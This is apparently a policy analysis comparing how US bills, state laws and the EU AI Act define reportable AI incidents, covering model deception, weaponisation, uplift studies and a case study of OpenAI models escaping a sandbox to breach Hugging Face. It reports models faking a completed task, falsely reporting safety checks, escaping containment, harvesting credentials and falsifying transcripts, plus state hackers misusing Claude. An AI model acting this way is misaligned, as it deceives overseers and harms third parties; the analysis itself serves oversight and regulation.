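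FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act, the broader federal draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, left deception out of its definition of a critical safety incident.

An event must meet all five elements of the trigger.

| Element | Evidence a developer would need |
|---|---|
| The model uses deceptive techniques | What the model reported, compared with logs of what it did and what information it had |
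| It uses them against its developer | Who received the false report and who relied on it |
| It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | A description of the control, and of what the control would have caught if the report had been true |
| This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | A test plan, written before the run, that states what the test was meant to provoke |
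| The manner of the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | An estimate of the risk before the event and another after it, with reasons for the difference |

None of the four texts defines "deceptive techniques". The FRONTIER Act requires only that the model use such techniques, so an event could qualify even if the developer's monitoring software caught a false report before anyone believed it. The Office of Rep. Trahan summarises the trigger as "the model deceiving its developer to subvert controls", which suggests a narrower test, because deceiving someone usually means succeeding.

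The requirement that the deception be aimed at the developer excludes much of what S. 2938 covers. A hospital's scheduling agent that gives the hospital's managers a false account of its work may have deceived an operator without deceiving the model's developer. Deceiving an operator is enough for S. 2938.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect the element on catastrophic risk to be the hardest to satisfy. A catastrophic risk is by definition already "foreseeable and material", so the trigger requires a material increase in a material risk. Suppose a developer raises its estimate of the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000. The risk has doubled, but it has risen by only 0.001 percentage points. The texts don't specify whether the relative or the absolute increase matters.

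In Illinois and New York, the 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident can start once a developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred, even without proof. But it may be unlikely that all five elements are met, even if each one is likely on its own. If a developer thought each had an 80% chance of being met, and the five were independent, the chance that all were met would be 0.8^5, or about 33%.

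Arnold and Llerena object that many incidents can't be identified as deception without the information that reports are supposed to provide. The reasonable-belief standard partly addresses this objection. However, Illinois requires only the date, a short description and why the incident qualifies, so officials would have little evidence to check the developer's conclusion.

### Whether a model must intend to deceive

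A forecaster who predicts sunshine on a day when it rains has misled people, but few would call that deception. This is why intent matters to these definitions. The argument that it makes them unworkable has three premises:

1. A system deceives someone only if its purpose is to give them a false belief.
2. Nobody can observe a model's purpose directly, so people have to infer it.
3. They must infer it from the model's outputs or from signals inside the model, and both can mislead.

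A developer can rarely be sure that a model has deceived anyone. Arnold and Llerena call deception "notoriously hard to define", especially if it depends on a model's intentions. They note, in discussing the Hugging Face breach, that apparent deception may be a system using every available means to solve its task.

A model's written reasoning and its internal signals can both mislead as evidence of deception. A model might write "the user won't notice" in its reasoning because it is imitating a character from its training data. Another might write nothing suspicious but give false reports because training rewarded reports that looked successful. A detector trained on a model's internal signals during true and false statements might learn some other difference between the two sets of statements, such as their subject matter.

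Evidence that can mislead can still be useful. In fraud cases, courts infer intent from what defendants knew, what they said and what they stood to gain. The comparison is imperfect because judges know far more about why people lie than anyone knows about why a model produces a false report. The risk of being misled is therefore a stronger reason for caution about individual cases than for abandoning the category.

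The behavioural reply is that deception does not need a purpose. On this view, a false report counts as deception if it predictably misleads people, because a developer who relies on it faces the same danger whatever caused it. This definition is much easier to apply but also much broader. It would cover a chatbot that confidently gives the wrong date for a battle, since the error will predictably mislead some readers.

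Regulators could narrow the behavioural definition by requiring that the model had information contradicting its report. They could also ask whether the model makes false reports more often when doing so would help it pass a check. Suppose testers give a model the same task 400 times. In 200 runs a supervisor relies on the model's report, and in the other 200 the supervisor inspects the work directly. If the model falsely reports success in 60 runs (30%) under the first condition but only 4 (2%) under the second, the difference would suggest that the false reports depend on the type of supervision, but it would not prove what the model intended.

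The wording of the laws only partly supports the behavioural view. "Deceptive" can describe an effect, as in a deceptive bend in a road. But the state laws refer to deceptive techniques used "to subvert" controls, and S. 2938 refers to behaviour "to deceive" people. Both phrases suggest a purpose. Even if a regulator defined "deceptive techniques" by their effect, a developer could still argue that its model had no purpose of subverting controls.

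Moran's bill comes closer to a behavioural test. "Attempting" implies a purpose, but "expressing" refers to outward signs of that purpose. A narrow reading of "expressing" would require the model to state its aim, which would exclude most successful deception. A broader reading, which makes more sense, would also include conduct that makes the aim apparent. However, another clause in the House text covers behaviour "suggesting" that a model is trying to copy its own weights out without authorisation, so a developer could argue that "expressing" requires something stronger. Using "suggesting" in both clauses would remove this argument.

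### A model that fakes a finished task

Arnold and Llerena describe a case reported by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI systems. METR asked a model to update a web app, and the model instead produced a screenshot of a fake version of the app.

If deception requires intent, it matters why the model made the fake. A simple coding error is unlikely, because producing a convincing picture of unfinished work takes extra steps. But training may have rewarded the model for output that looked like a completed task, without giving it any aim about what people believed. On the behavioural view, the reason doesn't matter. The model's conduct was deceptive if it presented the picture as the updated app, because a reader would predictably believe that the work was done. If it had labelled the picture a mock-up, there would be no deception on either view.

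The disagreement about intent matters under S. 2938, because the false screenshot would be scheming only if the model produced it "to deceive" an operator. It matters much less under the state laws, because the event would probably fall outside their deception trigger even if everyone agreed that the model had lied. The screenshot misled an outside tester, but it is unclear whether it also misled the developer, and a fake web app does not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

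Moran's bill mentions attempts to deceive "evaluators", so a developer that learned of the screenshot might have to report it if the bill covered its model. The bill could produce many reports, since METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks.

The outcome under the state laws could differ if the false report concerned a safeguard. Suppose a developer assigns a model to check whether a filter blocks 500 requests for help with biological weapons. The model runs none of the checks but reports that the filter blocked every request. Staff then release another model that relies on the filter, and later discover that the filter doesn't work. The model made the false report to its developer, outside any test of deception, and the report defeated a form of monitoring and concealed a serious danger.

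In that case, whether the state learns of the failure could depend on how the dispute about intent is resolved. The developer could say that the model had only produced the kind of message that usually follows a completed task. That defence would fail on the behavioural view, because the model's own records showed that it had run no checks.

Arnold and Llerena suggest that deception should be sufficient to trigger a report, but not necessary. They would also have developers report information that is unexpected, reveals advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, or shows that safety measures have failed. The 500 missing checks would then be reportable as a safety failure, regardless of the model's intent. "Unexpected" would also need a definition, but a developer can more easily compare an event with its written predictions than establish a model's purpose.

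### Deception during tests

The texts also differ on deception that testers deliberately provoke. The table assumes that an event meets every other condition of each definition.

| Where the deception occurs | S. 2938 | State laws and FRONTIER Act bill | AI Incident Reporting Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in a pre-release test designed to provoke it, with no sign that it would occur in deployment | Counts | Excluded | Excluded |
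| In the same kind of test, but with signs that it would also occur in deployment | Counts | Excluded | Reportable |
| In a test of something else, such as coding skill | Counts | Reportable | Reportable |
| In ordinary use | Counts | Reportable | Reportable |

S. 2938 has no exclusion for tests, which makes sense because its data are supposed to come from testing. But as with jailbreaks, a higher count might only mean that the testers were more skilful. The department would need to record how it obtained each result and separate deception that testers provoked from deception that arose unprompted.

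The state laws exclude deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so developers do not have to report every successful deception test as an emergency. However, this may also exclude the strongest warning a developer gets, because the exclusion has no exception for behaviour likely to recur in ordinary use. A developer could also try to widen the exclusion by adding a few questions about deception to every test and calling the whole exercise an evaluation of deception. A regulator could guard against this by looking at what each part of the test was designed to elicit.

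Some of the excluded findings could still reach the states, because all three laws require large developers to send regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. In Illinois and New York, these summaries are due every three months by default. A deception test could appear in such a summary, but the state might learn of it weeks or months later and in much less detail.

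Moran's exclusion applies only if the behaviour arose solely through a test designed to elicit it, the model was not in "production deployment", and the behaviour does not indicate similar behaviour in deployment. A developer could investigate the last condition by repeating the test with more ordinary instructions and searching its records of real use for similar cases.

The bill does not define "production deployment". If thousands of a developer's own engineers use an unreleased model every day, the developer could argue that the model is not in production because no customer has it. A regulator could reasonably reply that it is, because the engineers depend on it for real work.

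## Weaponisation by adversaries

A model that follows every instruction and deceives nobody can still be dangerous if the person instructing it is hostile. Part (B) of S. 2938's definition of an adverse AI incident covers "a risk of weaponization" by a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist organisation or "another adversary of the United States Government". The Senate bill ties the first two kinds of actor to official lists, but it does not define the third kind or the word "weaponization".

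Weaponising an AI system, in the narrow sense, means making it into a weapon or part of one, such as the software that steers an armed drone. The broad sense covers any hostile use, including stealing emails or spreading propaganda. The AI Incident Reporting Act bill uses the word in a third sense, for turning a flaw in software into a means of attack. The choice between the narrow and broad senses matters because much of the state misuse that AI companies have disclosed is espionage, which only the broad sense covers. Congress could settle which sense applies by listing the uses it has in mind.

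### The two official lists

S. 2938 takes its list of foreign adversaries from the Commerce Department's rules on technology transactions. On 7 August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of foreign adversaries* listed six: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The list still included Maduro although the United States had captured him in January. The Justice Department's similar list for its rules on sensitive data, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of countries of concern*, names Venezuela instead of Maduro.

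The Commerce Secretary can change the adversary list at any time, without notice or public comment, and a change takes effect once the Federal Register publishes it. The Commerce Department could therefore alter what the Energy Department counts as an adverse AI incident, even though the list serves a different purpose.

The second list names the groups that the Secretary of State has designated as foreign terrorist organisations. The Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) List* (2025) describes it as one of several that the government uses to impose financial sanctions, immigration restrictions and other penalties. The Washington Times (2025) reported that President Trump had added 25 groups to the list within twelve months, more than any earlier administration had added in four years.

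Many of the new entries are criminal gangs. WFTV's *Trump list of US-designated 'foreign terrorist organizations' in Latin America grows* counts 21 from Latin America and the Caribbean, including the Sinaloa Cartel and MS-13. If the Sinaloa Cartel had used a model to plan an attack in January 2025, the plan would not have counted in this category, though the same plan would have counted a year later. The number of recorded weaponisation incidents could therefore rise over that period without any change in what models could do or how gangs used them.

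### Who counts as "another adversary"

A gang on neither list, such as hackers who steal company data for ransom, would count only as "another adversary". The hackers are clearly adversaries of the companies, but less clearly adversaries of the US government unless they attack a federal agency.

The phrase gives odd results for lone domestic attackers. Someone who uses a model to plan an attack on a federal courthouse is arguably an adversary of the government, but if he planned to attack a shopping centre instead, he might kill more people and yet be less clearly the government's adversary. A court could exclude both attacks, because judges often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things like those before it, and the bill's other two actors are foreign. The counterargument is that the drafters wrote "foreign" for those two actors and omitted it here, so they may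 have meant to include domestic adversaries.

An ally's intelligence service might use a model to look for weaknesses in the State Department's email system. Part (B) would cover this operation if "adversary" means anyone who acts with hostility, but not if it means only a government with a lasting hostile relationship to the United States.

The list of actors hardly matters for an open-weight model, because Chinese intelligence officers, cartel members and the man in Ohio can all download the weights once the developer publishes them. At least one listed actor will almost certainly have a copy, so the only open question is what the model can do for that actor. The developer has no accounts to ban and no record of use. Users can also remove the safeguards, so testers would have to measure the model with them removed.

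### Definitions by capability

Other bills mostly focus on what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. S. 2938 also does this in one place, where it requires the Energy Secretary to report to Congress on "weaponization potential".

| Text | Who must be involved | What the model must do | Weapons covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938, part (B) | A listed foreign adversary, a designated terrorist organisation or another adversary of the government | Pose a risk of weaponisation | Any |
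| FRONTIER Act bill | Anyone | Give help that is "not publicly available", with a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber |
| AI Incident Reporting Act bill, weapons clause | Actors who would otherwise lack the capability | "Materially enable or accelerate" the development, acquisition or use of a weapon | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive |
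| AI Incident Reporting Act bill, cyber clause | Anyone | "Materially enable or accelerate" attacks on important software or infrastructure | Cyber |
| Latta amendment, capability clause | Anyone | "Substantially facilitate" the development or deployment of a weapon | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and offensive cyber |
| Latta amendment, actor clause | A listed "covered nation", or an entity it owns, controls or directs | Be stolen, weaponised, trained, developed or deployed in a way that significantly threatens national security | Any |

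Testers can apply most of these capability definitions before anyone has misused the model. If small groups can now do what only states could do before, as Townsend (2026) reported in September in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, capability definitions are also better suited to the change, because definitions based on a list of states will miss a growing share of the danger.

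But the bills differ on whether a developer must report a dangerous capability. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act includes help with weapons in its definition of catastrophic risk, so such help leads to a critical safety incident only if harm results. A developer that found the capability in a test would have to address it under its safety framework, but would not have to file an incident report. Representative Moran's bill would make the capability itself reportable, regardless of who the user was, though the report must name any "known or suspected threat actor".

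Moran's weapons clause has its own gap. The U.S. House of Representatives text covers help to actors that "would not otherwise possess such capabilities" at a scale, speed or level of sophistication that could pose serious risks. A state with a large chemical weapons programme arguably already has such capabilities, so the clause might not cover a model that made its work somewhat faster, even though that state may be better able to use the help than anyone else.

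### Uplift and the moving baseline

"Uplift" in Moran's clause is the usual term for what a model adds to an actor's abilities. One way to measure it is as a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

Suppose a group using textbooks and the internet has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack, and a 3% chance if it also uses a model. The ratio of the two chances is three, and the difference is two percentage points. If 100 such groups tried, access to the model would raise the expected number of successful attacks from one to three.

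The ratio and the difference between two probabilities can give very different impressions of uplift. A rise from 40% to 42% means two more attacks for every 100 groups, but the ratio is only 1.05. A rise from 0.001% to 0.003% is threefold, but it means one more attack for every 50,000 groups. Anyone reporting uplift should therefore give both probabilities.

The two probabilities don't account for how a model may change the number of people who attempt an attack. If the chance of success rose from 1% to 3%, and 300 groups tried instead of 100 because the attack looked easier, the expected number of successes would rise from one to nine.

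The baseline, which is the chance of success without the model, also changes over time. Suppose that a year later, other models and newly published research have raised it from 1% to 2.5%. The first model's uplift falls from two percentage points to half a point, even though nobody has made the model safer. An attack using it still has a 3% chance of success, three times the original baseline.

Policy writers use "marginal risk" to mean the risk that a model adds to what is already available. It is the right measure for deciding whether withholding one model would help, but it works badly as the only test for an industry. If six developers in turn each released a model that added 0.4 percentage points to the chance of success, each could describe its own contribution as small, but together they would have raised that chance from 1% to 3.4%.

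None of the bills specifies a baseline for measuring uplift. The FRONTIER Act's exception for public information rules out comparisons with other models, but its main clause, which refers to help that is "not publicly available", does not. A developer could therefore argue that anything a free chatbot will do is publicly available. Moran's word "otherwise" raises the same problem. A regulator could ask for uplift to be measured against two baselines, one that includes the other models on the market and one that stays fixed, such as the internet without AI.

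### Trials with novices

Researchers can estimate uplift by giving a model to one group and not to another. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and set them five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Participants worked without human guidance over 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-seven could use the internet and leading models with safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

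Four people in the group with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The measured uplift was slightly negative, but the numbers were too small to show whether the models helped or hindered. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Reliably detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 3% would take about 1,500 participants.

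Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that using a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but they chose this analysis after the trial, and the estimate's uncertainty interval included no effect. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. But the models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

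Tests on a computer show a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Experts with only the internet had also been tested on four of the sets, and the novices with models beat them on three. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

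The two results are compatible, because a model can correctly explain a procedure to someone who then fails at it through poor technique or the wrong materials. A regulator who relied only on the computer tests could overestimate what a novice would achieve in a laboratory, while relying only on the laboratory trial could lead to underestimating the current danger, because the trial used models from mid-2025 and AI has advanced a great deal since. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that the company's 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but the company can no longer give that assurance for its newest models.

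Both studies also tested novices, so they provide little evidence about a state's trained scientists, who might gain less from basic instructions and more from help with a hard research problem.

Governments also test models themselves, through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. Testing a model on its own measures its capability, but to measure uplift, testers also need to know how well people would do without it. Governments have an advantage over universities here, because their intelligence agencies may know where real weapons programmes got stuck. A model that could solve a problem that held up a real programme for two years would be more worrying than one that scored highly on a general biology exam.

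Trials and government tests suit the part of S. 2938 that covers "weaponization potential", but they cannot record actual cases of weaponisation, because the participants in a trial are volunteers rather than adversaries.

### Documented misuse by states

Evidence of actual misuse comes largely from the developers of the misused models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. By posing as employees of security firms, hackers got Anthropic's model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group (Fortune, 2025).

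Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. This share of the labour does not measure uplift, because a well-funded intelligence service might have broken into the same organisations without AI. However, AI could let such a service attack more targets. If each target takes the same total effort and a model does 90% of it, the same staff can attack ten times as many. The gain in this case was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, and the hackers had to check its output.

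The campaign would be an adverse AI incident under S. 2938 if espionage counts as weaponisation. It would probably not be a critical safety incident under the FRONTIER Act bill, because nobody gained access to the model's weights, the model did what its users asked, and the known harm was far below the catastrophic threshold. The developer would probably have to report the campaign under Moran's bill, because it revealed a capability that could speed up serious cyberattacks.

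Anthropic's 2026 report covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group of Russian-speaking spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, writes that the activity matches Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

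The Anthropic report also describes six cases connected with conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. These cases fit the ordinary meaning of weaponisation better than espionage does. A Russian team used Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones that could choose human targets and detonate without a person's approval. In Yemen, a cell used Claude to develop guidance software for a rocket. S. 2938's vaguer wording covers these cases more easily than the FRONTIER Act bill or the Latta amendment's capability clause, which both leave out conventional weapons.

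In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were moving from simple prompts to groups of AI agents that work autonomously (*GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2026). Google also found that Chinese and North Korean hackers use AI to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks (DiMolfetta, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, 2026).

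Unlike laboratory tests, company reports can establish that misuse happened, roughly when, and sometimes who was responsible, but they cannot show how common it is. Anthropic chose its cases because they were the most notable and novel, and Martin points out that the company gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse.

The report does contain one broader search, in which Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This shows a weakness in defining weaponisation by actor, because a count based only on who was using the model would have included all of these efforts.

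### Stolen weights and copied abilities

Every company report on misuse depends on the company being able to see what users do. If a state stole a model's weights and ran the model on its own computers, no one outside that state might be able to observe how it used the model after the theft.

S. 2938 does not mention theft, although a theft by the Chinese or Russian government would fit part (B) on almost any reading. The proposed FRONTIER Act covers any unauthorised access to the weights, whoever is responsible. Moran's bill adds attempted theft if the developer reasonably judges that the attempt "had a credible prospect" of success. Without that condition, a large company might have to report failed break-ins every day.

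A state or company can also copy much of what a model can do without obtaining its weights. In distillation, engineers ask one model many questions and train a second on its answers. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of doing this covertly, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. It says that its safeguards do not carry over to the copy, and that in its own research a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities even when the exchanges contained little about them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models, but the security concern does not depend on that interest.

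Of the bills compared here, only the Latta amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives expressly covers distillation. It includes a model's vulnerability to "systematic querying" designed to reproduce its abilities. The copying must either create a substantial risk of one of the amendment's other dangers or benefit a covered nation or an entity that such a nation owns, controls or directs. The case against Alibaba would be harder to classify under S. 2938, because the bill's adversary list names China and Alibaba is a company. Someone would have to show that Alibaba was acting for the state or was "another adversary" in its own right.

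### Who did it, and whether the model mattered

An incident counts under part (B) of S. 2938 only if it is attributed. The table shows what Anthropic could establish in six cases.

| Case | The user | The effect |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group, with high confidence | About 30 targets and a handful of confirmed break-ins |
| Espionage against Ukraine and others, 2026 | Consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard | Mail stolen from at least eight organisations, among other losses |
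| Guided rocket | A cell in northern Yemen, with no organisation named | A test firing that appears to have failed |
| Drone swarm | Probably freelancers in Russia, whose claims of state funding Anthropic could not verify | Software tested in simulation and partly loaded onto real hardware |
| Anti-torpedo system | Someone in China, probably linked to a defence manufacturer | A specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages |
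| Bird flu research | A researcher outside the US with a credible institution | Limited help, mostly clerical |

Only the first two cases come close to involving a listed actor. The Yemeni cell would count if it belonged to a designated terrorist organisation, but Anthropic does not name one. The Russian freelancers are not the Russian state, and nobody has confirmed the claims about funding that would indicate they worked for it.

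Users also try to hide their identities. One hacker used only stolen access keys for a month-long campaign against European political parties, so the traffic seemed to come from the keys' owners. A single reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was drafting a grant application for research on a family of dangerous viruses. Investigators used to treat skill as a sign of state involvement, because only states could run complex operations, but Anthropic reports that this no longer works. For example, two members of a group that spied on foreign governments were undergraduates at a Chinese university.

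It is just as hard to tell whether the model made a difference. Anthropic describes uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and assesses it by speed, scale and depth. Investigators therefore have to guess what would have happened without AI. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that the help was small because safeguards had confined the researcher to weak models. In the Yemeni case, the cell had already built simulation tools that did not need Claude. Even a confident judgement about one model may be incomplete, since some users whose requests Claude refused sent them to a competitor's model.

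An adversary can hide its intent even from the people doing the work. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of scientists on biological weapons, and most of them believed that their research was basic or defensive. Anthropic cites it as a precedent for the possibility that some researchers who use its models do not know what their work is for. If a modern programme worked the same way, neither the developer nor the researcher would know that an adversary was weaponising the model.

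An intelligence agency might know who a user really works for. It could have learned from an informant that a civilian institute works for a defence ministry, or from an intercepted message that a "freelance" team takes orders from an army. The government would then see an adverse AI incident in chat records that look like ordinary research to the developer. S. 2938 makes the Energy Department's testing classified, which would help the department use such intelligence, but the bill does not require developers to send it the chat records it would need to assess.

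A regulator could split the reporting between developers and an agency with access to intelligence. The developer would report what it can see: what the user asked for, what the model provided, where the user seemed to be, and how sure it is. The agency would then add who the user was and what came of the user's project. Moran's bill comes close to this, because it requires developers to name suspected actors and allows the Commerce Department to share reports with intelligence agencies.

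The agency should also publish its level of confidence, because the total can depend on how it counts uncertain cases. Suppose analysts examine ten incidents and are 70% confident for each one that a listed adversary was responsible. The expected number of such incidents is seven, but counting only cases above 90% confidence would give zero, and counting all cases above 50% would give ten.

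## The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach under each definition

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox with no direct internet access and turned off some of their usual safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities. The models left the sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

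About 1,200 AI agents were involved, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, October 2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, played a smaller part. The agents obtained some private data and login details from Hugging Face and used other people's accounts on four other services.

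The table applies each text to the breach, treating the bills as if Congress had already passed them.

| Text | Does the breach count? | Would OpenAI have to report it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Yes, as an adverse AI incident | No | The models went beyond their intended scope, but the bill contains no duty to report |
| SB 53 | Doubtful | Probably not | Three triggers require harm that did not occur, and the fourth requires deception that shows materially higher catastrophic risk |
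| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Doubtful | No, because neither was in force; probably not for a similar breach in 2027 | The same four triggers |
| FRONTIER Act bill | Unclear | Depends on the reading | The bill does not define "loss of control" |
| AI Incident Reporting Act bill | Very probably | Very probably, within seven days | The bill covers signs that a model is getting round safeguards or gaining unauthorised access, even without harm |
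| EU AI Act | Arguably | Arguably, and OpenAI did report it | The Act's wording suggests physical damage, but the European Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches |

LawAI notes that public data do not confirm whether the internal model passed the computing threshold that most of the American texts use, although OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The verdicts in the table assume that both models passed the threshold.

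### S. 2938

The breach meets several parts of the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario, most clearly part (D), which covers operating beyond the intended scope. In an extract OpenAI published from the agents' written reasoning, one agent describes the attack on Hugging Face as "potentially outside intended scope". Part (E), which covers unintended goals, also fits, because some agents stopped working on their own test questions and began collecting passwords and access for the group.

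Limb (A), on disobeying instructions, is less certain to apply because OpenAI had asked the models to attack something. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the models were told to hack, but not "to leave the building". If OpenAI did not explicitly tell them to stay inside, they may have broken a rule that existed only as a technical barrier. The bill does not specify whether a barrier counts as a rule under limb (B).

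Some agents also falsified their own transcripts, according to LawAI. Staff use transcripts to check what an agent has done, so this could count both as subverting oversight under limb (F) and as scheming.

The Energy Department would still have to decide whether to record the breach as one incident or as 700, one for each attacking agent. If it divided the number of attackers by the number of agents involved, it would get a rate of 58%. That rate would be misleading because the agents shared discoveries and persuaded one another to join in, so a statistician would treat them as one cluster. If the department counted one breach instead, it couldn't calculate a rate without knowing how many other tests OpenAI ran.

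The bill's ban on deployment would not have affected the internal model, because OpenAI used it only in-house.

### The state laws

Of the three state laws, only SB 53 was in force in July 2026. Nobody died or was injured, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited, so the three triggers that require harm do not apply. The breach therefore meets SB 53's definition only if the models used deceptive techniques to subvert OpenAI's controls in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

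In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the deception element might be met, but public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The falsified transcripts make this element easier to establish, because they mislead the developer about what it is trying to monitor.

KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better. The law excludes deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking against an assigned target, not to see whether the models would deceive it or attack a real company.

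The element on catastrophic risk is harder to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena argue that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential consequences of its actions, and that a breach with limited losses is a long way from mass injury or $1 billion in damage. Their doubt is reasonable, but the trigger concerns what an event demonstrates about future risk, and a model can demonstrate a dangerous ability without doing much damage. OpenAI wrote that the incident "implies these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings", which suggests that the company learned something about the risk.

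OpenAI's own safety policy defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which the company has promised to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Several experts told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, that the models in the breach seemed to have reached it. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 one level lower, as "High", and did not answer when Nolan asked whether those models were Critical.

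If OpenAI had raised either model to Critical because of the breach, the company could hardly have denied that the breach showed a materially higher risk. But Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, pointed out that the policy's wording leaves room for dispute. Another way to reach Critical requires a model to find unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in this breach may not have been severe enough.

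Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, also conclude that the breach probably falls below the reporting thresholds in all three states. California's government has since ordered recommendations for a definition that would cover such events.

### The two House bills

The FRONTIER Act bill would have required OpenAI to report the breach if "loss of control of such model" includes every escape from a sandbox. It would not have required a report if the phrase means that people cannot regain control, because OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July and later deactivated the internal model.

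The broad reading would also have required a much earlier report. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, so a 72-hour deadline starting then would have expired on 22 July, a day after the company disclosed the breach. But OpenAI has acknowledged that in late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. If that was a loss of control, and if the team's knowledge counted as the company's, the report was due by about 3 June, more than five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know the significance of what the team had seen. A legal duty to report might have led the team to pass on its observations.

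The breach more clearly fits the definition in Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, which covers signs that a model is trying to get round safeguards or gain unauthorised access. The agents did both. OpenAI's best defence would be the bill's exclusion for behaviour that arises only in a test designed to elicit it and doesn't indicate similar behaviour in deployment. OpenAI later found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

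That finding only partly supports the defence. A risk that falls by a factor of 100 can still matter when millions of people use a model. The test was also designed to elicit attacks on assigned targets, while the concern is that the agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report within seven days of learning what its agents had done.

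### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. LawAI argues that the breach was reportable, but its argument has several steps, and a developer could dispute most of them.

The first difficulty is that the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems. Under the Act, a model is essentially a set of weights, and a system is a product or other setup that uses a model for some purpose. The Act originally covered only systems. Legislators added rules for models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but didn't adapt the definition of a serious incident.

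Read literally, the definition probably excludes the breach. Nobody was hurt, there was no evidence of a sufficiently serious violation of fundamental rights, and EU law does not currently class Hugging Face as critical infrastructure. The remaining category is "serious harm to property", but in the context of AI systems "property" seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. OpenAI would have had a clearer duty to report if the agents had broken a $50 million machine than it had when they broke into a company whose software and data AI developers around the world use.

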